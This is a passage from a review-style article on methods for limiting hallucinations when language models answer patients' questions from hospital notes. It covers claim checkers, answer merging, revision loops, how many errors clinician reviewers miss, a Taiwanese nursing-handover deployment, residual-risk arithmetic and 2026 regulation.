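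Sentences can also lose their meaning when the program copies them without the surrounding text. "We started IV antibiotics for this right away" is useless or misleading without the preceding sentence about pneumonia. Copied text is also hard to read because it keeps the note's medical terms. For example, a relative who asks why the surgeons operated is told that they used "deep hypothermic circulatory arrest".

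The competition's word limit weakened the guarantee further. Gemma shortened filled templates that exceeded 75 words, so many submitted answers were no longer pure copies. In the aneurysm example, the shortening happened to help because it removed the words "due to" and reduced the mention of the wound to a cross-reference.

The system scored 42.0 overall in the 2025 task, against 30.7 for the organisers' baseline with Llama 3.3 70B. About half the sentences it cited were neither essential nor supplementary, which is more serious here than in other systems because the cited sentences go directly into the answer. A version with the small classifier scored 41.9. The team trained this classifier on 58,000 sentences from synthetic notes generated by Gemma, and ran everything on a private server. A hospital could therefore run the method on local hardware, and it adds only one or two model calls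 to the selection step.

### Rewriting a cited draft

The model doesn't need to copy the note if a second step can remove what the evidence doesn't support. In one version of the Yale team's system, a model first writes a draft that stays close to the note's wording and cites a sentence number for each fact. The model then gets a second prompt to rewrite the draft using only the cited sentences, keep the same medical terms and values, and remove the citation marks.

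In the best-rated answer to the antibiotics question, for example, this step should delete the claim about complications, which the cited sentence doesn't support. But "using only the cited sentences" is also a prompt instruction, so it has the same weakness as the original. The second step also receives the draft, so it may keep a plausible error, such as Llama 4's claim that the X-ray indicated low oxygen levels. It also can't restore a fact from a sentence that the draft didn't cite.

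The reported improvement is large but hard to interpret. The scores in the table come from the 20 development cases and all measure similarity to the clinicians' answers.

| System | Overall score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone, one step | 27.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2, draft and rewrite | 33.6 | 9.3 |
| Three models, 10 worked examples | 28.3 | 2.4 |
| Three models, 10 worked examples, with the faithfulness steps | 33.5 | 9.8 |
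| Three models, best result | 34.0 | 9.8 |

The first two rows differ in both model and method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. The third and fourth rows are a fairer comparison and show a gain of 5.2 points. However, the best result comes from the same three models, and it is unclear whether that system also used the two steps. The methods section suggests that all the answer systems did, but the results section treats the faithful version as a separate system.

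The gain also need not come from greater faithfulness. The drafting prompt specifies the note's wording, the third person and 70 to 75 words, all of which make an answer look more like a clinician's. The jump in BLEU, which measures shared wording, fits this explanation. Testing whether rewriting removes hallucinations would require counting the unsupported claims in the drafts and in the rewritten answers.

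The method needs only two model calls and does not require a cloud model, though the Yale team tested it only on large cloud models. A hospital that adopts it should keep the draft's citations for the clinician who checks the answer, instead of deleting them.

### Merging several answers

Majeedi and colleagues rely on agreement instead, keeping only the claims that recur in five answers written at a temperature of 0.9.

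The prompt doesn't define how many answers must agree. If a claim has to appear in at least three of the five, and each answer contains it with probability *q*, the chance that it survives is

P(keep) = Σ_{k=3}^{5} C(5, k) q^k (1 − q)^{5−k}

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of five.

| Chance that one answer contains the claim | Chance that the merged answer contains it |
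|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

Merging five answers by vote nearly eliminates rare errors but makes common ones more common. The answers all come from the same model and prompt, so they share the same bias. In the invented clopidogrel example, the model wrote the wrong drug, aspirin, 60% of the time. The vote would raise this to 68%. If the note-only instruction first lowered the rate to 30%, the vote would reduce it to 16%. Merging is therefore most useful when the prompt already works fairly well.

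The formula applies equally to correct claims. A grounded fact that appears in only 30% of the answers, such as a follow-up appointment mentioned once at the end of the note, will usually disappear too, so an answer can become less complete as it becomes more reliable.

Arvan and colleagues provide some evidence that links are more likely to be correct when repeated runs agree, although their task was linking a clinician's answer to note sentences. They ran the model five times and checked the proposed links against the official ones. Links that appeared in only one run were right 15% to 20% of the time. Those that appeared in all five were right 80% to 90% of the time, so at least one in ten was still wrong.

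Using different models for the candidates, as the Yale team did, should help where the models make different mistakes. It won't help much with an association such as stroke and aspirin, which will have appeared many times in all of the models' training data. Majeedi and colleagues came fourth in writing answers, but they don't report a score without merging, so we don't know how much merging contributed. The method uses six model calls per answer instead of one.

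### Checking each claim against the note

A claim checker compares the finished answer with the note, whereas the methods so far only try to produce a better answer. It usually splits the answer into claims and has a model judge each one against the relevant text. In principle, this can catch every kind of hallucination, including wrong links between true facts. It can't detect omissions or mistakes in the note itself.

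Some checkers are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model of 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking tests at one four-hundredth of the cost. *LettuceDetect* (2025) presents an open-source model that marks each word in the answer that the source doesn't support, without splitting the text into claims. Both models were tested on general text, and neither paper reports accuracy on hospital notes, where abbreviations and missing context could make the task much harder.

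*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test on hospital text. The system runs a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B on a local machine. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes about 35 gigabytes. For each claim, the system searches the patient's record for up to 50 relevant facts and classifies the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. Twenty-five clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians labelling each statement.

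In one example, VeriFact detected an error that word matching misses. A model-written summary stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. The patient did have septic shock and was intubated, but according to the nursing notes, the intubation was for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the claim as not supported and gave this explanation.

On model-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Two clinicians agreed with each other for 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues infer that the system may check facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the system because the final labels come from a majority vote. The vote removes much of the noise in individual clinicians' labels, so a single clinician would also agree with the final labels more often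 than with a colleague.

Most statements in those summaries were supported, so a checker that approved everything would also have scored high. The other statements are harder to judge, and agreement among the clinicians fell to 34% on claims from model-written summaries that at least one of them had labelled as not supported. VeriFact was also poor at telling contradicted claims from those that the record doesn't mention. This matters less for a reply to a patient, which should contain neither.

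Splitting a text into separate claims can create errors. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then gave their combined results. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test doesn't examine. A checker might reject such a claim even though the original sentence was acceptable.

Several newer checkers have reported results on medical text. In *CuraView*, Ye (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a model that a hospital can run itself, to find hallucinations in discharge summaries. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that uses no language model. The table also includes the checker from the cardiology guideline study described earlier.

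| Checker | Text it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact | Model-written summaries of hospital stays | Agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of claims |
| CuraView | Discharge summaries of 50 patients | Found 90.9% of the errors in its most safety-critical category; 76.5% of its flags there were right |
| Checker without a language model | Claims about MIMIC-III records | Scored 79.1%, against 70.7% for Claude 2 |
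| Cardiology guideline checker | Answers based on treatment guidelines | 45% to 51% of its refutations were right |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the checkers, and none of the tests used answers to patients' questions. The figures do suggest that false alarms are a bigger problem than the headline accuracy implies, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when the prompt works well and few claims are unsupported. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 18 of them along with 49 supported claims, so only 27% of its flags are right. If 100 are unsupported, 67% of its flags are right.

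A flag is more useful if it shows which words are wrong. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical text and tested whether detectors could locate them. A system that first converted the text into a network of facts did no better than chance, because it captured only about 59% of the content. A simpler check of whether the source entails each clause did far better.

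A check could use even less computation by relying on signals from inside the answering model, such as how strongly it attends to the note. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tested this on clinical summaries. For Qwen3-8B, a general model, only one way of calculating a score from these signals did meaningfully better than chance, though the signal was more consistent in a model with medical training. This is too weak to be the only basis for deciding whether to send an answer.

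### Revising what the checker flags

Once a checker has flagged a claim, the system can delete it, ask the model to revise the answer, or pass the case to a person. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on a task close to answering patients, in which models turned the account of a hospital stay into discharge instructions, using real notes from MIMIC-IV. Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

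| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a checker | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision after a check of medical terms | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision after a check with a prompted model | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Model trained to prefer revised texts | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Self-correction is the easiest check to add. Without a checker, it removed most of the contradictions but added unsupported claims, including five more about medicines. With a checker, the totals were lower, but the drop from 29 to 22 could easily be chance. The drop to 15 is more convincing, though still borderline.

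That last method uses the checker only during training, when the model learns to prefer its revised texts to its first versions, so the model needs no extra calls when it writes. The same training halved the count for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 26 to 13, but barely changed it for Gemma 3 4B, which started at 15. By contrast, training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the clinicians' own texts raised its count from 29 to 57. A hospital that trains a model on its clinicians' past replies could see a similar increase, since clinicians often include facts not in the supplied note.

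A more thorough approach repeats the check and revision over several rounds. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 4B wrote clinical notes from 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each version's claims, completeness and structure, and Gemma revised the note until it passed or reached the maximum number of rounds. The share of accepted notes rose from 27% without revision to 83% after up to five rounds, and the number of critical hallucinations fell from 26 to 6. GPT-4.1 gained much less, rising from 75% to 98% after up to three rounds.

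However, Claude both guided the revisions and judged the results, and no clinician checked the results. Some of the gain may come from notes that fit Claude's criteria better without being more accurate. Claude also accepted only 32% of the dataset's own reference notes, mostly because it rated the others as incomplete.

When the small model revised a whole note, it damaged parts that had been correct, and telling it to leave them alone didn't help. Fatehi and colleagues therefore had a program replace only the sections with flagged problems and keep the others unchanged. This would be useful for replies to patients too, where a program could replace only the flagged sentences.

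False alarms make revision risky because the model may "correct" a true statement. In the cardiology guideline study, about half of the refutations were wrong, and two independent checkers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.51). Revision still worked well overall. The first versions contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and after correction only 32 answers (1.7% of the total) still had a genuine error.

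Checking costs more than writing. In the experiment by Fatehi and colleagues, it accounted for 91% of the spending when GPT-4.1 wrote all the notes, and 99% when the small model wrote most of them. In the second case, the system made about 36 checking calls per note, at a total cost of 20 US cents. Long documents can require an impractical number of calls. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports that comparing two long notes sometimes took more than 500. A 75-word reply is much cheaper to check. The bile-duct answer contains ten claims, so it would need eleven calls, one to split it into claims and one to check each claim.

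For many hospitals, where the checker runs will matter more than what it costs. Gemma ran on a single desktop-class machine, but Claude did not, so every conversation still left that machine to be checked. VeriFact avoids this by using a local model with 70 billion parameters. Fatehi and colleagues suggest a smaller local checker, but they haven't tested how small it can be before it starts to approve bad notes.

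## Clinician review and the risk left after it

Automatic checkers miss some errors and flag many correct claims, so most developers want a clinician to read each draft before a patient does. Jonker and colleagues write that language models are inherently prone to hallucination and that a system like theirs should only assist clinicians, never answer patients by itself. The risk remains because the note-only instruction makes unsupported words less likely but can't block them.

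That argument shows that a further check is needed, but not that a clinician's review is a good one. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of model-written letters to cancer patients, uses a workflow that assumes reviewers catch every critical error. It warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and examine it less closely, may prevent this.

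### How many errors clinicians miss

Few studies directly measure how many errors survive clinician review, because researchers must first know which drafts are wrong. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports one such result. At a hospital in Seoul, a model with 8 billion parameters drafted discharge notes for 50 past emergency cases, and six emergency physicians each edited all 50 drafts. An audit of the drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted the invention, and the least experienced one left it in.

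That is a miss rate of one in six, or 17%, but it comes from a single error and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same 50 cases earlier, with only an hour's break in between, so they already knew what had happened to each patient. A clinician working through an inbox may not have read the discharge summary.

Editing did not clearly make these notes more accurate. Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been written, scored the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited ones 4.38 and the handwritten ones 4.20. The differences are small and the raters agreed poorly on correctness, but the scores show no sign of a large benefit from editing.

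In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and by telling the model what to change. When they could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 answers (24%). One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

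The doctors did catch some obvious errors. For example, one corrected a draft that told patients no needle goes into the eye during the operation. The study did not count the wrong drafts that the doctors missed, so the 24% is not a detection rate. The questions were also general, so an eye surgeon could judge the answers from experience. A reply based on a hospital note can be medically sensible but wrong about the patient, and a reviewer has to check the note to find the error.

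Acceptance rates have the same limitation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians supervised an AI system that had interviewed actors playing patients. They accepted its messages to patients, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the cases. They judged that 55% of the messages needed no clinically significant edits, close to the 58.3% for messages written by primary care physicians. The AI's messages may well have been good, but lenient reviewing could also produce a high acceptance rate.

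A pilot at NYU Langone Health suggests that clinicians sometimes review AI drafts leniently. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written hospital-course summaries than of the physician-written ones, but attending physicians who read the notes later found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. The second reading evidently caught errors that the first had missed, but few hospitals could have every portal message reviewed twice.

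Experiments with planted errors give the most worrying results, though none of them involves replies to patients. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The wrong suggestions were frequent (12 of 40), and the readers had first seen ten correct ones, which presumably built their trust.

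Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who received error-free ones.

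The information shown beside the draft may matter more. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, three of which came with a seriously wrong recommendation from ChatGPT. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. A claim checker could supply a similar signal for replies to patients. But a green light on a wrong claim might make the reviewer even less careful, and the trial's published average doesn't show how often that happened.

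*For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, cites a finding that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original rate. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and these are probably easier to notice than a fluent sentence about a complication the patient never had. The review also notes that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page.

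All these studies assume that somebody reads the draft. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 staff at a Romanian hospital who used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. On average they reported checking 70% of outputs line by line, though the true share could be lower because people may overstate their own diligence. Almost two thirds had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less.

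### What review costs

Drafts save time in some experiments. The Seoul physicians' median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds with drafts, although they were working on cases they had already written up. The eye surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds to deal with a draft. When they edited the draft, however, they took 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged.

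By these averages, an unedited draft took about 21 seconds to review. That is enough time to read a typical draft of some 60 words, but not to compare it with a source. At 240 words a minute, reading an ArchEHR-QA excerpt of 381 words takes more than a minute and a half, and reading a discharge letter of 1,000 to 3,000 words takes about 4 to 12 minutes. Correct citations shorten the search, but they can't help a clinician check a statement that something is missing from the note.

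A full audit takes far longer. Clinical Trials Arena reports that a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary. Mendel, which sells software for this purpose, took part in that research. A 75-word reply is much shorter than a medical summary, but no hospital will spend close to 92 minutes on every message.

Results from real inboxes are mixed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one of them, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. In another, Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, but clinicians reported a lower task load and less exhaustion.

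Clinicians also leave most drafts unused. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of them. The software wrote a draft for every incoming message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so staff had extra text to look through without any benefit. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in a study at NYU, but that reviewing and editing them may cancel out the saving.

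The largest recent analysis is more pessimistic. Dartmouth researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones from 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They conclude that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing a reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

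Clinicians can review drafts quickly if they accept most of them at a glance, but that kind of review offers little protection against errors. Checking each claim against the note takes up much of the time the drafts were supposed to save.

### The handover notes in Taiwan

Three hospitals of Taipei Medical University told a language model to use only the source data and required nurses to review its drafts, but still found one use too risky. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how, from October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the notes that nurses pass on at the end of a shift. For each section of the note, the hospital's software fetched the patient's data and sent it to the model with a separate prompt. The nurse then reviewed the draft, corrected it and pressed "Confirm".

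Every prompt included an instruction to use only the supplied input and to add no new values, assumptions or inferences. The vital signs task was very simple, since the model only had to copy the last eight hours of temperatures, pulses, blood pressures and similar readings and put them in chronological order.

During early testing, the model sometimes added an average body temperature that was not in the record. The article does not say whether these averages were calculated correctly. Even a correct average could mislead a nurse who took it for a measurement. For example, readings of 36.8, 36.9 and 39.1°C average 37.6°C, which hides the high fever.

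The team tightened the prompts and required a nurse to confirm every note, but still judged the remaining risk for vital signs clinically unacceptable. It therefore took the model out of that section and had the software display the recorded values directly. This was the right decision, because an ordinary program can copy numbers from a database into a table without adding made-up values.

The team kept the model for narrative material such as radiology reports, where it appeared more reliable. The article gives no error counts for either kind of text. It also doesn't explain why the model continued to extract blood glucose and laboratory results, which are numbers too. The prompt for nursing recommendations asked for priority interventions and preventive measures, which a model can't produce without inferring something, so the ban on inference can't have been strictly in force there.

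Nurses revised between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. This is a much larger share than the eye surgeons revised, but the logs don't show whether the nurses corrected errors, added news from the ward or changed the style. The counts also look doubtful, because at one hospital each of the three shifts has the same number of revised notes in October as in November (9,717, 11,886 and 11,884), although the total number of notes differs.

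The time saving looks substantial. A handover note took 3.5 to 4.3 minutes on average before the change and 1.2 to 2.5 minutes afterwards. The article estimates that the three hospitals saved 470 to 980 hours a month, but it counts each patient only once, while the logs contain nearly five notes per patient. At the 63 seconds per note from its statistical model, the October saving would be closer to 1,900 hours. However, the baseline covers only one month. The nurses' actual review time is unclear, because the reported time is always about 87% of the total, which suggests that someone calculated it instead of measuring it.

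A hospital could follow the same example when it answers patients' questions. If a patient asks for a test result, a dose or the date of an appointment, a program can insert the recorded value, and the model need only write the rest of the sentence. This keeps the model from misstating the value, but its explanation could still be wrong, so a reviewer would still have to read the reply.

### The arithmetic of residual risk

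Even a very reliable model gives many wrong answers if it answers enough questions. If each of an answer's five claims has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 4.9% of answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵). If the errors always occurred together, only 1% of answers would be affected, but all five claims in each would be wrong.

The number of faulty answers that reach patients also depends on the reviewers:

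faulty answers sent = N × p × m

N is the number of answers, p is the share that contain an error, and m is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. By the medical students' majority vote on the 2025 systems, p is 3.6%, which means the note contradicts 360 of 10,000 answers. The MACE estimate of p is 14%, or 1,400 answers. No study in this section measured m for replies based on a hospital note, so the table uses values from other tasks.

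| Basis for the miss rate | m | Sent, of 360 | Sent, of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition notes after human review | 12% | 44 | 172 |
| Invented splint in Seoul | 17% | 60 | 233 |
| The same, if 30% of drafts go unchecked | 41% | 149 | 580 |
| Very experienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 55% | 196 | 763 |
| Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion | 80% | 289 | 1,123 |

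The third row combines the Seoul result with the Romanian survey and assumes that every error in an unchecked draft reaches the patient. The rows based on the radiologists probably overstate the remaining risk, because the radiologists also misread about a fifth of the mammograms when the suggestion was right.

Other assumptions affect every row. The calculation treats all errors as equally hard to find, although an invented diagnosis is easier to notice than a false claim about cause. It assumes that clinicians send every draft, but in practice they discard most. It also leaves out unsupported claims that the note does not contradict, which are likely to be more common, and any mistakes that reviewers add. The 2025 systems are more than a year old, and a hospital should use its own error rate.

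Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. At a rate of 3.6%, about one draft in 28 contains a contradicted answer, and a better model would lower that rate. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for weeks has less reason to look closely, so missed errors could offset some of the gain from a better model.

The formula can also be used to calculate the highest error rate a hospital can accept in drafts. If a hospital wants at most 10 contradicted answers per 10,000 to reach patients, and its reviewers miss 17% of errors, no more than 0.6% of drafts can contain an error. If each answer makes five independent claims, no more than about one claim in 830 can be wrong.

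Some of the errors that remain could harm patients. In a study of cancer care by Chen and colleagues, included in the review by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. The study used hypothetical messages, and GPT-4 is an old model.

Clinicians also make mistakes without AI, so reviewed drafts should be compared with the replies clinicians would have written themselves. When Sharma and colleagues had other doctors rate the answers, 14 of those written from scratch counted as harmful, compared with 7 of those that began as editable drafts. The answers written from scratch were also very short, averaging about 90 characters, and may have been rated lower for what they left out. A reviewed draft can be safer than a hurried reply and still contain an error that the clinician would never have made.

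### Products and rules in 2026

The hospital systems in most of these studies write drafts for clinicians. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that most live trials ran in the inbox of Epic's record system, often with GPT-4, and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

Consumer products can answer patients' questions without a clinician reading the answers first, as ChatGPT Health does. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 and let users in the United States connect their medical records to it. The company describes this as a way to ground conversations in the user's own health information, and says the product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. This grounding is looser than a note-only rule because the chatbot is supposed to combine the record with general medical knowledge.

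California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. They must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law seems not to cover a consumer chatbot that a patient uses at home, because it regulates health care providers.

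The exemption requires a review, but not a thorough one. A 21-second glance removes the notice, as does a claim-by-claim comparison with the note. Patients who receive one of the 60 contradicted answers in the table's second row would therefore have no warning that a model had drafted it.

Hospitals may be tempted to use the exemption for reviewed messages because an AI notice slightly lowers satisfaction. In a survey of 1,455 people by Cavalier and colleagues, which the review by Hu and colleagues includes, respondents preferred AI-drafted replies to human ones but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. The law does not prevent hospitals from adding the notice to reviewed messages too.

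The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems used in healthcare by risk and places transparency duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that it does not govern clinicians' informal use of consumer chatbots, which still falls under data-protection law, professional standards and hospital policy. In their survey, 89% of regular users worked with ChatGPT, mostly to write referral and discharge letters. An error that enters a discharge summary this way becomes part of the source note.
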